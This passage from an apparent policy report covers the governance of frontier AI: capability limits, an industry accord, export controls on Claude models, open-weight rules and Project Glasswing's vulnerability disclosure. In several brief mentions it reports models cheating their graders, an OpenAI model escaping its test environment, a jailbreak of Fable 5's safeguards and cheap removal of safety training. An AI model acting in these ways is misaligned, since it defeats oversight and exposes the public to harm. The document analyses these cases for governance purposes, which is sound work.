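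The second objection is that a company could manipulate the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Each company currently measures loss on its own private code, so the curves show how fast each is improving but not which is ahead. Even on the same text, average loss per fragment can mislead because models divide text differently. If one model divides a page into 250 fragments with an average loss of 0.9, its total loss is 225. A second model that divides the page into 200 fragments with an average loss of 1.0 has a total loss of 200, so it predicts the page better despite its higher average. Evaluators could solve this by giving every company the same secret text and comparing total losses.

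Kaplan's last objection, quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), is that capping pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model that learns from rewards may learn to cheat to satisfy its grader, as OpenAI's swarm tried to do. In that case, the limit would slow progress somewhat but make each step riskier.

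Anyone can measure the perplexity of open-weight models, so they can be used to estimate roughly how much a limit could slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that models of the same perplexity have been improving 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 1.9 years under a limit, with a range of 1.3 to 2.9 years across the interval. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to closed frontier models, and treats this slowdown as the most that a limit could achieve. Companies that could improve their models only through later training would presumably spend more on it.

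Kaplan would therefore combine several measures, including a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. With more measures, a company gains less by cheating on any one of them, but the companies have more to argue about, especially if each favours the measure that would constrain it least.

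### Who is inside

The accord has a clear boundary, as Ostrom's first principle requires, but it does not cover the companies most likely to release a model that nobody can recall. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which develop many of the strongest open-weight models, have not signed. OpenAI and Meta have both published weights, but the signatories mostly keep their most capable models hosted, so they could still withdraw them.

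Amodei's plan makes agreement with China a separate step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he welcomes an American arrangement with China for a hotline to report incidents, but he also wants to keep the export controls that limit China's access to advanced processors. A hotline lets one country warn another after something goes wrong, but it doesn't commit either country to a limit.

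How long the members can go slowly without being overtaken depends on their lead. If they are *m* months ahead and cut their speed to a fraction *s* of their rivals' speed, the rivals draw level after

m / (1 − s) months.

If the leading developers had a six-month lead, which is within the recent range for hacking skills, and slowed to half their rivals' speed, the rivals would catch up in a year. A complete stop would shorten that to six months. Catching up may take longer, because some rivals learn from the leaders' published work and hosted models and would slow down too. But Amodei wants pacing to preserve America's lead, and to meet that condition the limit has to expire or admit new members within about a year.

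A single developer can make an irreversible release, so an agreement can fail if it leaves out even one capable developer. But adding members brings in companies with different interests, which can prevent the group from agreeing on limits.

### Who has a say

A meeting of companies satisfies Ostrom's third principle, collective choice, if the rule it sets governs only companies, but a rule on how much risk everyone else has to bear affects many people who have no say in the meeting. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's warning about a commercial race but asks why the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

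In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants in the exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the most widely supported proposals into a written constitution and trained a small model to follow it. About half of the public constitution's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's existing one, but it put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The resulting model showed less social bias in tests and did about as well in language and mathematics.

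Later exercises followed the same pattern. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from four countries to discuss how chatbots should behave. In 2025 OpenAI asked about a thousand people around the world to judge answers from its models. It compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and changed some passages.

All three exercises were about a model's behavior and values. None let the participants decide whether a company should release a model, delay it or never train it. The companies chose the questions and were free to ignore the answers. Nantucket residents were in a stronger position because they could refuse the engineered mice.

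The number of people affected is no reason to leave them out. A yes-or-no vote by a random sample of 1,000 people will usually come within about three percentage points of the result for the whole population, whether of a country or the world. The people sampled couldn't judge a technical test, but after hearing the evidence they could say how large a risk of a serious cyberattack they would accept in return for earlier access to a better model. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They don't propose a procedure for deciding this, but a vote by a random sample would be one.

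### What outsiders can check

AI companies can't see inside one another, so companies that agree on limits need monitors they all trust. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, is a good recent example. On 20 October 2026 it published a *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

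METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. METR gave much less credit to the safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

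METR saw material that the public didn't and published a critical judgement, which is evidence that outside monitoring can work. The judgement also supports a capability limit. If current models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, each new model weakens that reason, and a company needs better safeguards before it goes further. However, METR could review only what Anthropic chose to show it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank supervisor answers to the state and can stay even if the bank objects, while an evaluator who is there by invitation may hesitate to offend the company.

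Monitors also depend on what employees tell them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he regarded talking to METR as part of his job. The three wrote in a letter that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals might discourage others from disagreeing openly.

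An outsider cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and a researcher might reveal too much while trying to help an evaluator. But employees notice problems first, and even a justified dismissal can make the others cautious if they don't know what they may tell a monitor. A common rule could list in advance what staff may always share with an approved evaluator and send disputes to someone outside the company. This would partly meet Ostrom's sixth principle, quick and low-cost conflict resolution, which the published proposals barely address.

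A company's total computing power is easier to check than a model's aims, because training needs large data centres, electricity and many expensive processors, and suppliers know who buys them. But these purchases do not show whether the company is training a new model or serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore includes how the company divides its computing power, how much of its research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents. Evaluators from several organizations are to monitor such figures. If all members reported this breakdown of computing power, the figures would show a shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which is the evasion Kaplan fears.

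### What members could do to a defector

The accord has no penalties, so members would have to impose any sanctions themselves. They could start with a private warning, then state publicly that a company had missed a test. After that, they could stop sharing safety research and early warnings about software flaws with the company, and finally exclude it from the group. Customers, insurers and recruits might also be less willing to deal with it. Amodei writes that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He reports that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in the practice.

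Monitoring determines how strong these sanctions are. Suppose a company that secretly exceeds the limit gains an advantage *a* in each period until the others notice after *T* periods, and from then on loses *L* in each period. With each period worth a fraction δ of the one before, it will keep to the limit as long as

a ≤ L × δᵀ / (1 − δᵀ).

If *L* is 2, δ is 0.9 and the other developers notice a breach after one period, a developer has no incentive to break the agreement for an advantage of up to 18 per period. If they take six periods to notice, that limit falls to about 2.3. Even mild penalties therefore deter a breach much more strongly when an embedded evaluator reports it during training than when rivals learn of it once the product goes on sale.

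Members could also threaten to abandon the limit themselves if one of them breaks it. The threat is easy to carry out, and companies would probably take it more seriously than any other, but it punishes everyone. The public would bear most of the loss, while the members would go back to racing as they did before.

The formula has another weakness if AI can rapidly improve itself. A company that believed a secret lead would leave everyone else permanently behind would give little weight to later periods. Recursive self-improvement, the main reason for the agreement, is therefore also the development most likely to break it.

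### Competition law

Ostrom's seventh principle is that the state recognizes a community's right to make its own rules. For companies, the main obstacle is competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to restrain themselves. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good motive is a weak defence. An American engineers' society barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, saying that whether competition is good for safety was a question for Congress. European law is more flexible because it can exempt an agreement that promotes technical progress, shares the benefits with consumers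 and restricts competition no more than necessary. But in 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler, in regular technical meetings, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

Legally, that agreement and a limit on AI both restrict how good a product may become, even though the first made the air dirtier and the second is meant to make people safer. Common safety tests and shared warnings about dangerous flaws are probably lawful if the companies remain free to exceed them. The legality of a joint ceiling on capability is much more doubtful, and that of a joint refusal to supply a company that broke it would be more doubtful still. The six signatories' strongest sanction would be for Nvidia and the others to cut off a defector's computing power together, but that is also the sanction most likely to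 bring them to court.

Pachocki's proposal may be easier to defend because, as Kaplan describes it, each developer would adopt the limits individually. Companies can copy one another's public promises without making an agreement. But a court may still find that they made an agreement if they promised only because they had arranged it in private.

A government can remove much of the difficulty that competition law creates for such agreements. The American Defense Production Act allows federal agencies to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against competition lawsuits. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. Congress could write a similar exemption for AI safety. The White House accord provides neither protection. The president's approval makes a federal case less likely for now, but it would not stop a customer or an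 excluded rival from suing. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on both AI self-improvement and the general pace of development. Legal limits would also bind companies that never joined a voluntary agreement, if they were within the country's jurisdiction.

### Why the companies might want a limit

An agreement among a handful of developers has advantages over rules for millions of downloaders. The members are few, they meet repeatedly, and their most important inputs are expensive and hard to hide. They can also act before a model is released. For models that only they can build, such an agreement may be the closest thing frontier AI has to a working commons institution.

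The developers' interests are less reassuring, because a limit could raise their profits even if it made nobody safer. Suppose six companies each earn 30 a year from their models and spend 20 on replacing them before a rival does, leaving each a profit of 10. If all six agree to halve that spending and none falls behind, each makes a profit of 20. Customers would wait longer for better models, and smaller rivals would find it harder to join the six.

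A company that profits from a limit has less reason to break it, which helps the agreement last. A fishing community has the same incentive when it keeps strangers off its grounds and sells its catch for more, but AI developers can more easily shift the harm from a badly set limit onto outsiders.

Outsiders could reduce the conflict of interest by deciding when a limit begins and ends, using evaluators who don't depend on the companies for access. The companies would lose some control over their own rules, but they have little choice if they want a limit they can enforce, because competition law would require a public authority to approve it anyway.

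## The US export order on Claude and control by the state

A government can bind a developer without its consent. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### From the letter to the restored models

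Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defending software. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no details of the danger. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Customers kept access to the company's less powerful models, according to Fortune (2026).

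The government acted after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two incompatible accounts of how serious it was. David Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor, already known flaws.

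The company then tried the same tasks on other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could write the one piece of attack code Fable 5 had produced. One was Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot, which an order to Anthropic could not restrict. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the danger. But it says that researchers from CAISI, the government's testing centre, also examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

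Access returned in steps. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 26 June Commerce let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. On 30 June Anthropic received a further letter saying that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models.

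*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in *Foreign Policy In Focus*, takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar abilities are available elsewhere. This is plausible, but the government may also have lifted the order because it had obtained the changes it wanted.

### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

The US Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

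The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations also let Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second ground odd, because that rule concerns countries such as Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality, including civilians in Canada.

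American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. Much therefore depends on what Anthropic releases when somebody uses its model, and Rozenshtein considers three possibilities. The first is the model's weights, which are the clearest case of a technology. But they never leave Anthropic's computers, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees, some of whom the company might need to repair the fault. The second is particular answers, such as working attack code, which Commerce could control if they contain information necessary for making or using some other controlled item. Commerce could also claim that any use of the model is an export, but that would be the hardest to show.

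Commerce's past guidance counts against that last claim. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

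A possible objection is that a foreign company can send a hosted model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation, so access would amount to a slow release of the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to ordinary software. People can sometimes, with effort, work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export. Arguably, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a hosted model a deemed export either.

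The case against Commerce looks stronger under the rules as they stood in June, though Congress could reverse this with a short law. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the control a week later. The legal doubts did not change the order's immediate effect, because Anthropic complied before disputing it.

### What the order could not have done to published weights

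If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June instead of hosting the model, and people had downloaded them at the rate they later downloaded GLM-5.3, about 410,000 times a month, there would have been some 41,000 downloads by the evening of 12 June. No order to Anthropic or to American websites could have recalled those copies. The new classifier would not have helped either, because it runs on Anthropic's computers and not inside the weights.

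American export law has the same gap, because it makes an exception for software that is already widely available to the public. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of the most capable models' weights, but it exempted open-weight models, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

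Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have worked far worse than controls on physical goods. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, when the United States controlled strong encryption much as it controlled weapons. Copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for three years, then dropped the case without charges, while the program continued to spread.

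Joe Khawam, a lawyer who writes for the national security journal *Lawfare*, accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. But he argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, places where many people depend on a few suppliers whom a government can reach. For open-weight models, the obvious candidates are the developer before it publishes, the companies that distribute or host the model, and the makers of the processors it runs on.

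A licence requirement before publication would apply while there is still only one copy to control. It would probably face a constitutional challenge in the United States, where a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code as a form of expression. Weights may be easier to restrict, since nobody wrote them and people can't read them. Even if the requirement survived a challenge, it would bind only developers under US jurisdiction, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

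American officials have therefore also considered measures against companies that distribute or host models. An article in Lawfare describes reported plans to put Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's access to American goods, and to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. More than 230 technology companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Like other measures aimed at hosts, liability would affect most ordinary businesses but not a criminal group with its own machines. An Entity List designation would make it harder for Moonshot to build its next model, but the models it has already published would remain available.

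### Controls on chips

Advanced processors are physical objects that only a few companies can make, so a state can control them much more easily than files. Training and running models both require these processors, but in very different numbers. If a developer needs 50,000 processors for four months to train a frontier model, export controls that halve the number it can get would extend the training to eight months. By contrast, about ten processors can hold the published weights of GLM-5.3. If customs officers stop 99 of every 100 smuggled processors, a group that tries to import a thousand still receives the ten it needs.

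Chip controls can therefore delay new open-weight models but do little about those already released. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) similarly concludes that controls slow China's overall progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead. A delay is still useful if defenders use the time.

Export controls are harder to enforce once the chips have been sold. In early 2026 the United States was licensing sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia processor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the licence conditions are hard to audit after delivery. A proposed Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that processors remain in authorized places, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). That would bring monitoring closer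 to that of an irrigation canal, where everyone can see who is taking water, although a processor's location doesn't reveal which model it is running.

### The European Union's duties for open models

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers instead of restricting exports. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a society-wide danger, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of open-source models are normally excused from some of the Act's paperwork, but they lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk. They must then test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, just as the provider of a hosted model must. The Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, including Chinese and American developers.

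Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine such a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order would work for a hosted model as the American one did, but for published weights it would stop only new official downloads.

Someone who modifies a model can become its provider under the law and take on these duties. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a company that retrains it with more than 10²⁵ becomes a provider and is responsible for the changes it made.

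This threshold covers major redevelopment but not the removal of safeguards. Toh and Jain cite the experiment that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. At $2 an hour for a processor that performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $200 buys about 10²⁰ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold in the example. A much lower threshold would burden thousands of hobbyists and small firms that adapt models for harmless purposes, and people who remove safeguards to commit crimes would ignore it. A rule based on what a modification does, instead of how much computing it takes, would fit the danger better, but somebody would have to test each derivative model.

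### China's framework and its unused power

China has more influence over open-weight releases than any other state because several of the leading developers are Chinese. In September 2026 it issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which first appeared in 2024. The 2025 version had already warned that defects in an open model pass to everything people build on it, and that criminals can retrain such models for their own purposes. The framework is national guidance on which risks developers and regulators should manage, not a licensing law. China's binding rules on generative AI mainly cover services for the public in mainland China, so they hardly apply to someone abroad who downloads the weights.

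The Chinese government wants both openness and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping's speech in July called for open source and sharing, but also for "security and controllability". Many foreign readers noticed only the first part. That month Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models, according to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, two months after the new framework. The framework has evidently not stopped strong releases, although it may have encouraged the precautions that both companies took. If China required approval before publication, the rule would bind the developers that the American accord leaves out.

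### What state control adds, and whom it overrides

Unlike a commons institution, a state can punish someone who needs nothing from it, and it can force a company to comply without first persuading it. Voluntary limits among developers lack this power, and BLOOM's licence had it formally but not in practice. If the June jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks described, a body that had to consult its members first might have taken weeks to do what Commerce did in an evening.

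That power ends at the border. On 13 June Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised it as a model that any company anywhere could run on its own hardware. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Both were almost certainly in development before the order, since such models take time to train and prepare, although an article in Lawfare presents their release as the market's response to it. But the order gave foreign customers a good reason to prefer weights they could keep, so cutting off hosted models without warning may increase demand for models that nobody can switch off.

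The speed of the order is easier to defend than its lack of a standard. Commerce published neither its evidence nor a test that other companies could apply to their own models. In February the Department of War had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking capabilities. Some observers suspected that the government was punishing a company it disliked. There isn't enough public evidence to tell whether it was, but a published standard would have made the suspicion much easier to check. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

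The people affected had no part in the decision. According to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and most of them presumably could not vote in American elections. Partners who used Mythos 5 to find flaws in important software lost access to it for two weeks. The case resembles one in Burkina Faso, where the state stopped the mosquito project after the villages had agreed to it. In both cases officials may have known something the public did not, but they gave the people affected no way to question it.

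One advantage of the order is that Commerce could correct it. If it was a mistake, the mistake lasted 18 days. That is a reason to let a state briefly delay a release on incomplete evidence, but not to let it ban a release indefinitely, because people lose out for as long as they go without a useful model.

The United States has since moved towards more regular control. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a review of frontier models before release, which HSF Kramer (2026) calls voluntary only in name because it was backed by the threat of export controls. *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (DW, 2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July after an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment. By October the administration had a framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes as effectively a licensing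 system. The framework was still unpublished, so it was unclear which models it covered.

### Nesting community rules inside state rules

Ostrom thought communities could govern themselves and still accept a state. Two of her eight principles, recognition and nested layers, leave room for a government. She wrote that successful institutions often mix public and private elements.

One of her cases in *Governing the Commons* shows how such a mixture can deal with a user who refuses to cooperate. In the 1930s, cities and companies near Los Angeles were pumping more groundwater from the Raymond Basin than rain and streams replaced. Pasadena sued the others in 1937. The court asked the state's engineers to measure how much water the basin could safely yield, and the users then negotiated proportional cuts to their pumping. One water company refused to sign, but the court imposed the cuts on it,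 and California's Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 1949.

Decisions about publishing frontier models could follow a similar pattern. Toh and Jain describe three ways of deciding who may access a model: developers classify their own models, regulators set legal thresholds, or an independent body certifies the result. They prefer the independent body but note that the three can be combined. A nested arrangement would give each a different task.

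| Level | What it decides | What keeps it in check |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, researchers and security teams | How to test models and stage releases | Outsiders take part, and the national authority can reject weak rules |
| Independent evaluators | Whether a copy without safeguards exceeds the agreed limit | They publish their findings and do not need the developer's permission to test |
| National authority | How much risk is acceptable, whether to delay a release, and how to punish a breach | It hears a random panel of citizens, gives written reasons and faces a court |
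| International body | Common tests, and warnings to other countries | It has no power over a country that refuses to join |

Work on parts of the first level has already begun. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it permits, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily people can find the technique. Companies know these details better than officials do, so it makes sense for them to write the scale. But a government should decide what score justifies switching a model off, since the companies lose revenue whenever that happens. If this scale had been in force, Commerce could have stated its score for the Amazon jailbreak, and Anthropic could have disputed that score using the same criteria.

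For an open-weight model, the procedure would have to end before publication. Suppose a developer announces a release, and evaluators retrain a copy and find that it exceeds the limit for hacking. The authority orders a 90-day delay and gives its reasons. Meanwhile, the developer may host the model, reduce its hacking ability or appeal. After 90 days, the authority must either renew the order with new evidence or let the developer publish. The automatic end matters because an indefinite delay might otherwise suit both officials and companies that sell hosted models.

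Adding levels also makes it more likely that a safe model will be stopped. If developers, evaluators and the authority each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three miss it in only 0.8% of cases. But if each also wrongly stops a safe model 10% of the time, at least one of them will stop it in 27% of cases. A system that lets every level veto a release therefore needs a quick appeals process and should exempt models well below the frontier.

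The international level is the weakest. Toh and Jain suggest a standards body like the one that maintains the Internet's technical protocols. That body works because a computer that ignores the protocols can't communicate with the others, but a model that violates a safety standard runs just as well as any other. No court has authority over everyone who can publish a model, as one court did over everyone who could pump water from the Raymond Basin.

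## Project Glasswing and shared defence

Even if no authority can stop every release, people can still limit the damage a released model does. An article in Lawfare argues that if anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, keeping such models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing public and private computer systems. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before other developers caught up. The project was an attempt to increase societal resilience, one of the four dimensions in Z.ai's framework.

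### Who got the model and what they found

Anthropic announced the project on 7 April 2026. According to Nolan (2026), the company had not released the model publicly because it feared a rise in large AI-driven cyberattacks. Anthropic chose the members itself. Its *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

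In June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organizations, many of which supply services such as power, water and health care, in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic and, for most members, could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. These companies searched their own code, so they could fix flaws without asking anyone.

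Open-source software is harder to repair because the people who maintain each program are often a few volunteers, even though banks, hospitals and phone makers rely on it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such programs. One of six outside security firms reproduces a suspected flaw, judges how serious it is and reports it to the maintainers, though some maintainers ask for the raw findings. The maintainers then have time to fix the code before anyone publishes the details. The software industry calls this coordinated disclosure, and the usual deadline has been 90 days.

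Anthropic publishes running totals for all its models and for flaws of every severity. These are the figures for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

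Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. That share should rise, since some reports were only days old, but the contrast with companies that repair their own code is large. Customers of Claude Security, which uses a weaker model, patched over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). The November figures largely support his complaint about patching.

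### Maintainers' time as a common-pool resource

Maintainers' time is the scarce resource. Almost anyone can send maintainers a report, and each report leaves less time for the others, so their time is a common-pool resource, unlike published weights.

Suppose a maintainer has ten hours a week for security and needs two hours to check a report, whether or not it is correct. She can check five a week. If four companies each send her three a week, her backlog grows by seven. After ten weeks, 70 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait 14 weeks, even if it describes the most dangerous flaw. Each company gets the credit for its own reports, while the delay falls on everyone who uses the program, so the companies have the same incentive to overuse her time as Hardin's herdsmen had to overgraze their pasture.

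Real maintainers are in a similar position. Several told Anthropic that they had very little capacity left, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. They were already receiving many poor AI-written reports from other people.

Disclosure resembles a traditional commons in other ways. The companies and maintainers deal with one another repeatedly and often know one another by name. They can also correct most mistakes. If a patch breaks something, the maintainer can publish a better one the next day, and if a deadline proves too short, the group can lengthen it for the next flaw.

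### The rules defenders already use

Makers of Linux, a free operating system, have shared secrets of this kind for years. Debian, Red Hat, Amazon and others each distribute their own version, so a flaw in the common code affects all of them. They prepare fixes together on the private linux-distros mailing list, whose rules appear in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. The table compares those rules with Glasswing and with the rules in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

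| | linux-distros | Glasswing and Anthropic's disclosure rules |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Applicants need a year's record of prompt repairs and someone to vouch for them. The discussion is public. | Anthropic selects the members and sets security requirements. |
| Contributions | Members take on particular jobs, such as testing patches. | Members search their software. Anthropic supplies credits, donations and outside reviewers. |
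| Monitoring | Members watch for leaks and missed dates, and the list publishes how long each secret lasted. | Anthropic publishes its totals and a ledger of findings. |
| Leaks | The member must warn the others at once, investigate and report back. There is no scale of penalties. | Anthropic hosts the model, so it can end a member's access. |
| Disputes | People debate the rules on a public list. | Anthropic usually accepts a maintainer's view of how serious a flaw is. |

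The Linux list's monitoring is unusually open. Openwall recorded 139 reports from January to October 2026, which stayed secret for 8.6 days on average. The limit is 14 days, and several reports exceeded it. The longest stayed secret for almost 58 days, and the public notice that ended the secrecy called the original report "AI slop". In October, all 22 reports stayed within the limit.

The duty to contribute discourages members from taking warnings without giving anything back. It also makes membership difficult for small volunteer teams, whose users need the warnings just as much. Even the existing members are stretched, and nobody has taken on the role of backup for developing fixes.

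The list has also changed a rule that didn't work. It normally treats a flaw as public once a repair appears in publicly available code, but developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the system, publish repairs before they announce what was wrong. By 2022 this clash had discouraged members from enforcing the rule. Solar Designer (2022), who runs the list, set out the choices for public discussion in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel*. Strict enforcement would have meant a conflict with the kernel's security team and fewer reports to the list. Two days later, Solar Designer added an exception for kernel flaws that the team was handling. The problem was resolved quickly and with little effort, as Ostrom's sixth principle requires.

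A case in May 2026 showed the danger of leaving repairs in public view. A researcher named Hyunwoo Kim had privately reported Dirty Frag, a flaw that lets an ordinary user take control of a Linux machine, and it was to stay secret until 12 May. The Record reports that somebody else published an attack on 7 May, so Kim released his own account before a patch was ready. In iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, Trevor, who had published the attack, said they found the clue in a public code change and had not known about the secrecy. No penalty could have prevented this, because a secrecy rule binds only people who learned the secret from the group. As AI makes it easier to spot flaws in public code, such accidents should become more common.

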